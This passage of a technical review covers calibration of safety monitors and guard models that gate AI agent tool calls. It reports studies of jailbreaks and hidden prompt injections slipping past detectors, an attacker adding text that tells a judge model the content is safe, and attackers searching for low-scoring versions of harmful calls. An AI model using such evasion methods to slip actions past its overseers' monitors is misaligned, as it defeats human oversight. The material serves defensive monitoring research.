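Suppose reviewers label $n$ randomly chosen allowed calls and find no harmful one. If the true share of harmful calls is $q$, a sample this clean has probability $(1-q)^n$. The upper bound at confidence $1-\delta$ is the value of $q$ at which that probability falls to $\delta$:

$$(1-q)^n = \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - \delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

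At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about $3/n$.

| Labelled calls, none harmful | Upper bound on the harmful share (95%) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

The upper bound on the harmful share is lowest when the sample contains no harmful calls. For a sample of 3,000, that bound is 0.10%. One harmful call raises it to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%. A monitor that is good enough can also fail the test. If the true share is 0.05%, half of what the operators will accept, a sample of 3,000 contains no harmful calls only 22% of the time.

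The number of labels a gate needs depends on its allow threshold, $r/a$, where $r$ is the cost of a review and $a$ is the cost of a missed harmful call. Operators need about $3a/r$ labelled cases, with no harmful calls among them, to bring the upper bound on the rate of harmful calls down to this threshold. Each label costs about as much as a review, so the sample costs roughly $3a$, the same as three missed harmful calls. If a missed call costs as much as 100 reviews, operators need 300 labels. If it costs as much as 10,000 reviews, they need 30,000, which may be more cases of one kind than the monitor sees in a year.

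The bound assumes that the labelled calls are independent and the labels are correct. Calls from the same session tend to be harmful or harmless together, so 3,000 calls from 30 sessions are much weaker evidence than 3,000 calls from separate sessions. A sample can also look clean because reviewers missed the harmful calls. If they recognised only 13.6% of harmful calls, the share Anthropic's testers caught at the approval prompt, 3,000 clean labels would bound the harmful share at 0.73% instead of 0.10%.

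Operators who want separate bounds for several groups also have to account for the greater chance that at least one bound is wrong. The simplest correction divides $\delta$ by the number of bounds. With 100 bounds and 95% confidence overall, the numerator rises from 3 to 7.6, so each group needs about two and a half times as many labels.

### Escalating a whole class of decisions

*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (Lazem and Teahan, October 2026) shows what happens to a group with too few cases. The study tested when a compressed language model can replace the full-precision original in accepting or rejecting candidate terms and answers drawn from patient summaries. The compressed model decided a case when its logits for "accept" and "reject" differed by enough, and the other cases went to the original. The aim was for the two models to disagree on at most 5% of the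 decisions left to the compressed one. The study counts a disagreement as an error, whether or not the original was clinically right.

With a single threshold for both kinds of decision, all eleven models met the target overall. But when the compressed OpenBioLLM-70B rejected something, the original model's decision differed 17.4% of the time. Rejections made up only about 7% of the compressed model's decisions, so they had little effect on its average.

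Lazem and Teahan then required the upper bound to be at most 5% for acceptances and rejections separately. They tried 50 thresholds for each class at an overall confidence of 90%, which leaves $\delta = 0.10/100 = 0.001$ for each bound. The lowest bound that a class with $n$ calibration cases can reach is therefore

$$1 - 0.001^{1/n}.$$

A class needs at least 135 cases before even a perfect record brings this bound below 5%. BioMistral-7B rejected only 4 of the 1,250 calibration cases, so its lowest possible bound was 82.2%. OpenBioLLM-70B rejected 91, which made its lowest possible bound 7.3%. The gate therefore had to send every rejection by these two models to the original, and would have had to even if the compressed models had always agreed with it.

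A third model, MMed-Llama-3.1-70B, also had all its rejections escalated. It had enough cases to reach a bound of 4.7%, but so many disagreements that the best threshold gave a bound of 8.4%. More labels could release the first two models from full escalation if their decisions prove reliable. For the third, more labels would probably confirm that disagreements are frequent, and fixing that requires a better model.

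Tool calls would raise the same issue. An operator who wants a 1% bound at 95% confidence for each tool has to escalate every call to a tool with fewer than 299 labelled uses, even if the tool is harmless. The ECE does not show this uncertainty, because a rarely used tool adds almost nothing to the average and a few clean labels give no sign of error.

### A gate that missed its target

Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, used the estimate instead of the bound and reported the result. Laya Typed-Decisions is a small open model that answers fixed-format questions about business records, such as how severe a security incident is. Nandakishore reproduced its published accuracy (76.7%, against 76.6% reported), then built a gate that accepts an answer if the model's confidence reaches a threshold and escalates it otherwise. The target was an error rate of at most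 10% among accepted answers. Answers counted as wrong if they differed from another language model's labels, so the study measures agreement with that model rather than correctness.

Nandakishore fixed the procedure in advance. On 1,000 labelled decisions, a threshold of 0.70 gave an error rate of 9.2%, so the gate used that threshold. On 1,000 new decisions, the error rate was 14.0%.

The gate looked better than it was because the same 1,000 decisions were used twice, first to recalibrate the model's confidences and then to choose the threshold. The recalibration method, isotonic regression, fits a flexible curve whose only constraint is that it never falls. The fitted curve gave low confidence to answers that were wrong in those 1,000 decisions. The new decisions were not harder. When Nandakishore ranked answers by the model's original confidence and accepted the same share in both sets,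 14.3% of the accepted answers were wrong in the first set and 12.7% in the second.

An upper bound on the error rate would have given a warning, because at the threshold of 0.70 the 95% bound was 11.6%, already above the 10% target. Requiring the bound to be below 10% would have led to a threshold of 0.80 and an error rate of 10.1% on the new decisions. The gate would have escalated 47% of decisions instead of 33%. Nandakishore worked this out after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the failure itself. A second model that Nandakishore trained with the same recipe missed the target by less, with its error rate rising from 8.7% to 10.3%. Nandakishore recommends using a bound, and also recalibrating on one half of the labelled cases and choosing the threshold on the other. The strict version of Lazem and Teahan's procedure similarly takes candidate thresholds from 250 decisions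 and computes the bounds on others.

Cases that the model saw in training are even worse for fitting temperatures. When Nandakishore fitted temperatures on decisions from the second model's training data, that model's ECE on the test set was 0.087, compared with 0.024 when they were fitted on separate cases.

The released Laya model also shows that an accurate ECE can lead to the wrong escalation rate. Its mean confidence was 55.3% and its accuracy 76.7%, and accuracy was above confidence in every bin. When all the gaps have the same sign, the ECE equals the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, however the cases are binned. Every binning therefore gave 0.214, and this agreement was not evidence that the estimator was well chosen. With the original confidences and a threshold of 0.70, the gate escalated 81% of decisions, and 99.5% of the answers it accepted were right, so it needed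 to escalate less. A rule that escalates more when the ECE is high would have made it escalate more, because the ECE does not include the sign of the error.

### Labels from escalated cases only

All of these estimates assume a random sample of the relevant cases, but most labels a working gate collects come from cases it escalated. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes this as the selective-labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. Medical researchers have long known a version of it as verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients, estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy can be wrong for patients in general. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation and financial auditing among the fields affected.

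In the tool-call table, a gate that allows calls scored below 0.05 and blocks those scored above 0.80 sends the other 900 of the 10,000 calls to reviewers. The lowest bin contains 180 harmful calls, 39% of all the harmful calls in the table. The gate allows these calls, so reviewers never label them, and the operators learn of them only if somebody notices the damage.

Reweighting the labels won't fix this. The usual corrections for a biased sample give extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, but if the gate escalates only calls that score above 0.05, no labelled call has a score of 0.01. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the earlier decisions. If reviewers also open some allowed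 calls because they look odd, the labels depend on information that nobody recorded. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats this as data missing not at random, where selection bias remains because nobody can adjust for unobserved information.

The remedy is to audit some allowed calls at random. The gate gives each call a known, non-zero probability $\pi_i$ of an audit, and a random draw decides. The probability can depend on the score, but the draw must not depend on anything else that is related to harm. If $Y_i$ is 1 for a harmful call and 0 for a harmless one, the estimated share of harm among $N$ allowed calls is

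$$\hat h = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i\ \text{audited}} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Each labelled call $i$ has weight $1/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is its probability of being labelled. A call with a 5% chance of an audit counts 20 times, because on average it represents 20 such calls. This weighting makes the estimate unbiased, and the same weights correct the observed frequency in any score bin. Reviewers always label escalated calls, so those calls have a weight of 1.

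The lowest bin's 9,000 calls include 8,000 scored 0.006, of which 8 are harmful, and 1,000 scored 0.042, of which 172 are harmful. If the operators audit 5% of the first group and half of the second, they audit about 900 calls and find, on average, 0.4 harmful calls in the first group and 86 in the second. Dividing the total found by 900 would give a harmful rate of 9.6%. The weighted estimate divides each group's count by its audit rate, which gives $0.4/0.05 + 86/0.5 = 180$ harmful calls, or the correct rate of 2%.

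The weights remove the bias but leave the estimate uncertain. About two times in three, the audit of the first group finds none of its 8 harmful calls, and the estimate for that group is zero. When it finds one, the estimate is 20. If all 400 labels are clean, the upper bound on the group's rate of harmful calls is 0.75%, or 60 of the 8,000. Operators therefore still need a bound for each group, and they have to decide where more labels would help most. They can audit a call after it has run, which avoids delaying the agent but doesn't prevent the harm.

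### Estimates without labels

When traffic changes, the old labels may no longer apply, and new ones take time to collect. Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, trained detectors of network attacks on a public dataset covering five days of traffic. The ECE was at most 0.001 when the training and test cases were random samples of the same traffic, but about 0.4 when the test cases came from a later day. A large labelled sample from the earlier days would have given a tight bound on the error that was wrong for the later day.

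Methods that estimate the new error from unlabelled cases have to assume that something has stayed the same. One such assumption is prior probability shift, in which only the proportion of harmful cases has changed. Suppose a monitor used to score 60% of harmful calls and 2% of harmless ones above 0.5, and it now scores 7.8% of all calls above 0.5. If $x$ is the new proportion of harmful calls, then $0.60x + 0.02(1-x) = 0.078$, so $x$ is 10%. The operators can then correct every score with the formula given earlier.

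This fails if a new kind of harm appears. On the later day in Santillana's test, many of the attacks were port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open connections. The training data contained no port scans, and the detector scored them much like ordinary traffic. Attacks made up 55.5% of the cases in that part of the test, but the label-free methods estimated at most 4%. In the example above, a new kind of attack that scored above 0.5 only 2% of the time would not raise the estimate, however common it became.

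Operators can instead assume covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs has changed. They then give more weight to old labelled cases of the kinds that have become more common, such as the deletions in the earlier example. This works only if the old data contain every kind of input the monitor now sees and attackers have not found more harmful ways to use the same inputs.

Without some assumption of this sort, operators can't estimate the calibration error from unlabelled cases, because the same inputs and scores are compatible with any rate of harm. They can still use those cases to detect a change in the traffic. Santillana does this by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If it gets 40% wrong on a balanced mix, where guessing would get 50% wrong, there is some set of inputs whose probability has changed by at least 0.2. Operators can treat such a change as a reason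 to escalate more. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the traffic may still have changed, since a better classifier might have succeeded, so this result isn't a reason to escalate less.

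## How well calibrated safety monitors are on attacks and unfamiliar inputs

Like Santillana's network detectors, monitors for language models become less reliable on attacks and unfamiliar kinds of harm, although the size of the drop depends on the monitor and on what it reads. Most of the evidence comes from public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled prompts and answers, so it shows how wrong the scores can be but not how often they are that wrong in real traffic.

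### Prompts and answers under attack

In 2024 Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. These models are now old, but later studies have found several of the same problems. Six of the nine can score both prompts and answers. The table gives their ECE in percent on ordinary benchmarks and on a set of jailbreak prompts and the answers various chatbots gave to them.

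| Guard model | Prompts, ordinary | Prompts, under attack | Answers, ordinary | Answers, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 69.3 | 22.7 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 59.6 | 23.2 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 46.2 | 24.0 | 20.8 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7 | 40.4 | 26.1 | 21.5 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0 | 54.4 | 19.4 | 12.1 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 34.9 | 18.8 | 13.1 |

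The average calibration error on prompts rose from 21% on ordinary benchmarks to 51% under attack, while the error on answers hardly changed (22% and 20%). An attacker writes the prompt but controls the answer only indirectly, and Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts differ more from ordinary text than the answers do. These results favour monitoring an AI system's outputs or actions when the operator can choose.

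A guard can classify attacks well but still give poorly calibrated probabilities. WildGuard had the best F1 score on the attack prompts, 92.8%, but its ECE on them was 34.9%. F1 combines the share of harmful cases a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are right.

A monitor's calibration on answers also depends on which chatbot wrote them. Llama Guard's ECE under attack was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. Each group had fewer than 70 answers, and small samples inflate the ECE, but hardly by enough to explain a difference of 39 points. An operator who replaces the chatbot therefore needs to measure the monitor's calibration again, even if the monitor and the users stay the same.

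Some guards also judge an answer partly by the prompt that came before it. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard labeled the answers "unsafe" 42 percentage points more often with the unsafe prompts, and WildGuard did so 31 points more often. Two guards that use separate instructions for prompts and answers barely changed their verdicts.

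### Low calibration error with many misses

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, drew about 200 cases from each of seven benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and gave the same cases to general-purpose language models and dedicated guards. These are the results for five of the general-purpose models, in order of ECE:

| Model | ECE | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 54% | 10% |
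| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 8% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 26% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 10% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 8% | 85% |

Under a rule that ties caution to the ECE, OLMo would rank as the most reliable of the five and Llama as the least, yet OLMo misses seven times as much harm as Llama. OLMo's calibration error is 0.310 on harmful cases and 0.063 on harmless ones. Llama's is 0.030 on harmful cases and 0.730 on harmless ones, so its large ECE comes almost entirely from false alarms.

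Escalation also helps OLMo less than it helps a model whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If a gate sends the half of cases with the lowest confidence to a reviewer, Gemma's error rate on the other half is 8%, compared with 17% on all cases. OLMo's is 25%, compared with 32%.

The four dedicated guards were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models and raised fewer false alarms, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful cases. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and the benchmarks contain many more. ShieldGemma's ECE was 0.178, below the average of 0.205 for the general-purpose models, which missed only 18% of harmful cases. A monitor can therefore fail to recognise some types of harm and still have a normal ECE.

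The ECE can also fail to distinguish mild mistakes from confident ones. Lek and colleagues compared thirteen guards on seven benchmarks using the ECE and the negative log-likelihood, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability a guard gave to the true label. A harmful case with a score of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum being averaged, and one with a score of 0.001 adds 6.9. The ECE is based on distances from the true label, which are almost the same for these two cases, at 0.9 and 0.999. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 had nearly equal ECEs, 12.6% and 12.7%, but their negative log-likelihoods were 0.50 and 1.69. Llama Guard 4 must have made many more extremely confident mistakes, or more extreme ones.

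Lek and colleagues also counted how often each guard was wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard made such mistakes substantially more often than their own model, LLaDA-Guard, although it was slightly better at ranking harmful cases above harmless ones. A gate that escalates only uncertain cases would send none of these mistakes to a reviewer.

### Monitors that are almost always certain

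Some monitors give hardly any intermediate scores. Na examined GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. With thresholds anywhere between those extremes, a gate could escalate at most 0.2% of cases. Lowering the allow threshold from 0.01 to 0.001 to compensate for poor calibration would make almost no difference. The operator can only trust the zeros or send all of them to a reviewer.

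The extreme scores also make it hard to control false alarms. When Na limited the guard to flagging at most 1% of harmless cases, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones. Asking the guard several times would produce few intermediate scores. When Na generated the reasoning repeatedly for the same cases, two runs gave different verdicts for only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases, so most votes would be unanimous. When votes were unanimous, Derner's vote-only robot gate either acted on every clear instruction or questioned every one.

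This false certainty may come from guards reacting to single phrases. Lek and colleagues showed several guards prompts a tenth at a time. Many guards jumped from low scores to near-certainty when a suspicious phrase appeared, even if the rest of the prompt made it harmless. In one example, moving the phrase "credit card details" within the sentence could reverse the verdict. Such a guard can be just as certain that a harmful request is safe if the request lacks suspicious phrases.

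### Injection detectors on new kinds of attack

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three small detectors made to catch such instructions, along with Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model used for the same task. For each model, Biswas chose a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard dataset, then kept that threshold for other kinds of attack. The table gives the share of attacks that scored below it.

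| Detector | Direct injections | Hidden in a document, harmful content | Hidden in a document, harmless wording | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 55% | 65% | 69% | 14% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 53% | 22% | 69% | 1% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 84% | 90% | 97% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 31% | 47% | 81% | 8% |

The three detectors missed more than half of the direct injections, even though these attacks come from the same dataset as the harmless prompts used to set the thresholds. All four detectors did well on jailbreaks, which resemble the data they were built to catch. They did worst on hidden instructions that change what the assistant does but contain nothing that looks harmful.

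Biswas emphasises how certain the detectors were when they missed an attack, but the choice of threshold largely guarantees that certainty. The three thresholds were 0.004, 0.021 and 0.028, so every missed attack scored below 0.028, and one minus the score had to average at least 0.97. The measured average was at least 0.99 for every detector and kind of attack with enough misses to measure. The low thresholds are still informative, because they show how low attacks can score. For the larger Prompt-Guard, 99% of harmless prompts scored below 0.004, and so did more than half of the direct injections. A gate that allows calls scoring below 0.01 would have allowed all of those injections.

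The study's clearest example of a misleading average is the larger Prompt-Guard's result on hidden instructions with harmful content. Its ECE over all cases looks acceptable at 0.062, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. Attacks made up 7.2% of the test set (60 attacks and 778 harmless documents), so a detector that gave every input a score of zero would have an ECE of 0.072, hardly worse than Prompt-Guard's. For hidden instructions with harmless wording, attacks made up 16.2% of the cases, and both Prompt-Guard models had an ECE of 0.159. In both tests, the ECE mostly reflects the share of attacks Biswas included.

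Calibration error measured only on attacks can also mislead. Every attack has the true label 1, so this error is one minus the average score on attacks, and it is high for any detector that cannot tell attacks from harmless text. Monitor A in the earlier example was perfectly calibrated, but it scored every call 0.02, so its error on harmful calls alone would be 0.98. A large error on attacks is therefore a sign that the gate will let attacks through, but it does not show that recalibration would help.

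Whether recalibration can help depends on how well the detector still ranks attacks above harmless inputs. On hidden instructions with harmless wording, the Qwen judge had an AUC of 0.91, so it usually scored attacks above harmless documents. It still missed 81% of the attacks because it gave both groups low scores and the old threshold was too high. A new threshold, chosen with labelled examples of this kind of attack, could catch many of them. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of the harmless documents. Its AUC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing, and moving the threshold cannot improve that because it does not change how the detector ranks documents.

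Biswas ran the hidden instructions against two small open models, and about two in five worked. Those that a detector had missed worked about as often as those it had caught, so the missed attacks were not just weak attempts.

### Errors that cancel across tasks

An average over tasks can hide errors in opposite directions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied eight language models that predicted human decisions and then chose whether to act on their prediction or escalate. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, and its actual accuracy was 78%. But its estimates for particular groups of cases ranged from 38 percentage points too low, for a group of loan applications, to 27 points too high, for a group of Wikipedia comments that might be toxic.

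DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred these estimates from how often each model escalated. They first told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases, and recorded how often the model escalated at each level of accuracy. They then withheld that information and found the accuracy that would have produced the same escalation rate. This method assumes that a model escalates for the same reasons in both settings. Across all models and groups of cases, 201 of 304 estimates were too high.

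Suppose a wrong decision is four times as bad as an escalation, so a model should act alone only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. If its accuracy on some comments is 60% but it overestimates this by 27 points, it acts as though its accuracy were 87% and escalates too little. If its accuracy on loans is 90% but it underestimates this by 38 points, it acts as though its accuracy were 52% and escalates decisions it could handle. An operator who looked only at the average error of two points would leave the escalation rate alone, even though it is wrong in both cases.

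### Changing the wording of the policy

Some monitors judge cases against a written safety policy, which an operator may edit without realising that this changes the monitor. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested whether verdicts change when a policy is reworded but keeps its meaning. Language models judged records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe under an original policy and several rewritten versions, and three people checked which versions were equivalent. A model can change its verdict even when given the same prompt again, so Weng and colleagues subtracted the rate at which that happened from the rate of verdict changes they measured.

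Among four small judge models, equivalent rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond this background rate. For three of the four, the most disruptive edit moved the exceptions from their rules into a section at the beginning. The judges also responded to real changes, and replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. But between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts came from equivalent rewording on clear cases, where changing the verdict was a mistake. The share from clear cases would probably be larger across the whole benchmark with ambiguity labels, because only about 10% of its cases are ambiguous and Weng and colleagues deliberately used equal numbers of ambiguous and clear cases.

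Hu found that an even smaller edit, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", had a similar effect. On one benchmark of moral judgements, OLMo missed 80% of the harmful cases with the original letters and 2% with the letters swapped, but its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. Hu tested four models on three benchmarks, and in 4 of the 12 combinations the swap changed the main type of error from misses to false alarms or vice versa.

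A measured calibration error applies only to the policy and prompt in use when it was measured. If operators use a language model to label the cases on which they calibrate a monitor, rewording the labeling model's policy can also change the measured error, even though the monitor is the same.

### Why the errors collect among allowed cases

A gate allows the cases with the lowest scores, where a monitor's errors are hard to see, partly because harm is rare. Biswas proves that if $m$ attacks out of $N$ cases have scores near zero, they contribute at most $m/N$ to the ECE. Twenty missed attacks among 10,000 tool calls therefore add at most 0.002, however much damage each one does, and their contribution shrinks towards zero as harmless traffic grows.

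Benchmarks often contain about as many harmful cases as harmless ones, unlike real traffic. Hu found that most of the general-purpose models needed a temperature of around 6 or more to be calibrated on balanced data. At a temperature of 6, a raw score of 0.0001 becomes a probability of 0.18. If only 1% of real calls are harmful, correcting for that rate lowers the probability to 0.002, and the gate allows the call because this is below its threshold of 0.01. But if the call belongs to a campaign in which half of the calls are attacks, 0.18 was the right probability and the gate should have escalated. Whether to escalate therefore depends on the rate of harm, which the operators may not know.

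Calibration data also become outdated. The detectors in Biswas's test did well on jailbreaks and poorly on hidden instructions, so a labelled sample containing only jailbreaks would have greatly overstated their performance on the newer attacks. Training a guard on a benchmark's data can also inflate its results on that benchmark. Hu therefore separately reports two guards' results on benchmarks that overlap with their training data.

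The most serious problem is that attackers search for harmful inputs that the monitor scores low. Ordinary users don't know how the monitor will score their requests, so even perfect calibration on their traffic doesn't protect against this search.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a perfectly calibrated monitor scores 10,000 tool calls, 100 of them harmful, and gives 2 of the 100 a score below 0.01. An attacker then adds 50 harmful calls. For each one, the attacker writes 100 versions, tests them on a copy of the monitor and sends the version with the lowest score. If each version independently has a 2% chance of scoring below 0.01, the chance that at least one of them does is

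$$1 - 0.98^{100} = 0.87.$$

About 43 of the 50 calls now get past the gate, so the number of harmful calls it allows rises from 2 to 45. If each one counts as a loss of 100, the total loss rises from 200 to 4,500. The ECE rises from zero to at most 50/10,050, or about 0.005. If the operators lower the allow threshold by that amount, from 0.01 to 0.005, they stop only the attacks that score between the two values, and the attacker can look for versions that score even lower. Versions of the same request tend to get similar scores, so 100 attempts help the attacker less than this calculation assumes. But a good attacker learns from each attempt, which makes later ones more likely to succeed.

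Experiments in other fields show how much more often detectors fail when inputs are chosen to fool them. *Watching the wrong thing*, a study of detectors for faked audio, compares small changes chosen to fool a detector with random noise of the same strength. The chosen changes reversed the detector's verdict on 91.9% of the clips under attack, while the noise did so on 0.09%. The attacker in that study had access to the detector's internals. Biswas used a program without such access to rewrite prompt injections as innocent-looking text, and it still raised the detectors' miss rates to nearly 100%. Some rewritten injections no longer worked, so Biswas tested them on a model before counting them as successful attacks.

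An attacker can damage calibration without causing any wrong verdicts. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes changes to images that raised classifiers' ECE more than tenfold in many cases while accuracy stayed the same. An attacker could use the same idea to overload a gate's reviewers by making the monitor uncertain about verdicts it had correctly reached with confidence.

### What recalibration and retraining can repair

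Recalibration works well on familiar kinds of cases. Hu fitted one temperature per general-purpose model on half of the benchmark cases and tested it on the other half. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. OLMo's ECE fell from 0.125 to 0.048, but its verdicts did not change, so it still missed 54% of the harmful cases.

The benefit mostly disappears when the new cases are attacks. Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on a benchmark of ordinary prompts and applied them to jailbreaks, where the average ECE of the six guards fell only from 50.8% to 49.1%. Another method, which needs no labelled cases, measures a guard's bias towards "safe" or "unsafe" on a blank input and corrects its other scores for that bias. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe. This correction reduced the average error on jailbreaks to 43.9%, still far too high for a gate to treat the scores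 as probabilities. When the guards classified answers instead of prompts, the correction increased the average error of the nine guards.

Changing how developers build and train guards may do more to improve calibration. Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard to hide some of the words in a text and compare how well it can restore them when it assumes the text is safe and when it assumes the text is unsafe. A single suspicious phrase then has less influence, because the guard must also account for the other words. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of the thirteen guards, 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for the largest Qwen3Guard, but its ECE ranged from 1.9% to 16.0% across benchmarks. When the same trained model gave direct verdicts instead, its classification was worse on every benchmark they compared, which supports the new method. They did not compare calibration in this way, however,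 so the training data or the underlying model could account for some of the better calibration.

Na avoided the extreme scores of the reasoning guard by training a guard that outputs its probability directly. Its ECE was 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. Setting aside the half of the cases it was least confident about lowered the error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%. The guard was also less confident on images, where it made more mistakes, so a gate would escalate more of them without a separate rule. However, these were benchmark cases that nobody had chosen to get low scores from this guard.

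Training a model to decide when to escalate is easier than training it to estimate its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small Qwen model to compare the expected penalty for a mistake with the penalty for escalating, but it still needed to be given its expected accuracy on each type of case. With that information, it made the right choice almost every time, including on a task it had not seen in training. Without it, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly about 84% of the time, but only 48% to 68% of the time when a mistake carried four times the penalty of an escalation.

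Larger models often do better. In Hu's tests, Qwen2.5-32B missed 9% of harmful cases and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.126, compared with 26% and 0.195 for the 7B version. The comparison is rough because Hu ran the larger model under slightly different conditions. Weng and colleagues found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning changed no more of GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts than repeating the same prompt did, although 31% of the changes they saw were on clear cases. In Biswas's test, even the larger Prompt-Guard missed 69% of hidden instructions with harmless wording.

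Combining different kinds of monitor may help, because an attack on one can be obvious to another. Biswas added text to each attack telling the Qwen judge that the content was safe. The judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The larger Prompt-Guard's fell from 56% to 4% and ProtectAI-v2's from 68% to 19%, because both detectors reacted to the added text. A gate that escalated whenever any of the three raised an alarm would have caught most of these attacks. An attacker who knew about all three monitors would instead look for inputs that score low on all of them.

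## Moving the thresholds when the calibration error is known or bounded

Suppose the operators of the tool-call gate know that a monitor's scores are off by at most $\varepsilon$. A call scored $p$ then has a true probability of harm between $p-\varepsilon$ and $p+\varepsilon$. The thresholds of 0.01 and 0.80, which follow from how bad each kind of error is, apply to the true probability, so the gate needs a rule that works with a range.

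### The interval rule

One cautious approach is to judge each action by the highest expected cost it could have anywhere in the range. Allowing costs most at the top of the range, where its expected cost is $100(p+\varepsilon)$. Blocking costs most at the bottom, where its expected cost is $5(1-p+\varepsilon)$. Escalating to a perfect reviewer costs 1 wherever the truth lies. If the gate takes the action with the lowest of these three costs, it

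- allows when $p + \varepsilon < 0.01$,
- blocks when $p - \varepsilon > 0.80$,
- escalates otherwise.

| $\varepsilon$ | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.800 |
| 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.802 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.805 |
| 0.01 | never | 0.810 |
| 0.05 | never | 0.850 |
| 0.20 | never | never |

An error of 0.005 halves the range of scores that the gate allows, and an error of 0.01 eliminates it, while the block threshold hardly moves. This is an exact version of the original proposal, except that the block threshold rises instead of falling.

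The number of extra reviews this causes depends on where the scores lie. In the earlier example with a finer score, 8,000 of 10,000 calls had a score of 0.006. With $\varepsilon = 0.003$ the gate allows all 8,000, and with $\varepsilon = 0.005$ it escalates all of them.

A gate that cannot escalate has no good choice when the range of possible true probabilities includes its threshold. *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* (2025) derives the best rule for this situation as judged by regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the true probability. The rule picks one of the two actions at random, with odds that balance their possible regrets. For a tool call with a true risk between 0.02 and 0.08, allowing it has a regret of up to 3.4 and blocking it has a regret of up to 2.9, so the rule blocks 54% of such calls. An attacker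 could get past this gate by sending the same call until it was allowed. Escalating the call avoids the random choice but requires a review.

The interval rule assumes that a review costs the same whether or not the call is harmful. If reviewers miss one harmful call in ten, escalating a call with a true risk of $q$ costs $1 + 10q$, and the block threshold without calibration error is 0.27. If the operator picks the action with the lowest worst-case cost, the threshold falls as the error grows, to 0.25 at $\varepsilon = 0.06$, so more calls are blocked. This happens because reviewers' misses cost most at the top of the risk range, where blocking costs least. An operator who prefers to block only when blocking is better across the whole range would raise the threshold to 0.33 at the same error. Both policies are reasonable ways to be more careful, but they move the threshold in opposite directions.

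### What a bound on the ECE covers

The interval rule needs an $\varepsilon$ that holds at every score, and a bound on the ECE does not supply one. Rossellini and colleagues show how little an overall bound implies about a part of the scale. If the overall error is at most $\delta$, the average gap among cases with scores in an interval $I$ is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{P(\text{score in } I)}.$$

They prove this for their Cutoff Calibration Error, which is never larger than the ECE, so it also holds for the ECE. With an ECE of 0.021, as in the table of tool calls, the bound on the average gap in a band that holds 1% of the traffic is 2.1. No probability can be wrong by more than 1, so this bound does not limit the gap at all. Even in a band with 80% of the traffic, the average gap could be 0.026, and single scores could be much further off.

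Suppose 10 of 10,000 calls get a score of 0.005 and all 10 are harmful, while every other score is exactly right. The ECE is 0.001, and lowering the allow threshold by 0.001 would still let all 10 calls through.

The ECE does bound the average extra loss from acting on the scores. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, when losses run from 0 to 1, using the scores with a single threshold adds at most the ECE to the average loss per case, compared with using the best possible correction of the scores. Here a missed harmful call counts as a loss of 100, so the extra loss is at most 100 times the ECE. In the example with 10 harmful calls, that bound is about 995 over all the traffic. The actual excess is nearly as large, at 990, because allowing those calls produced a loss of 1,000 and reviewing them would have produced a loss of 10.

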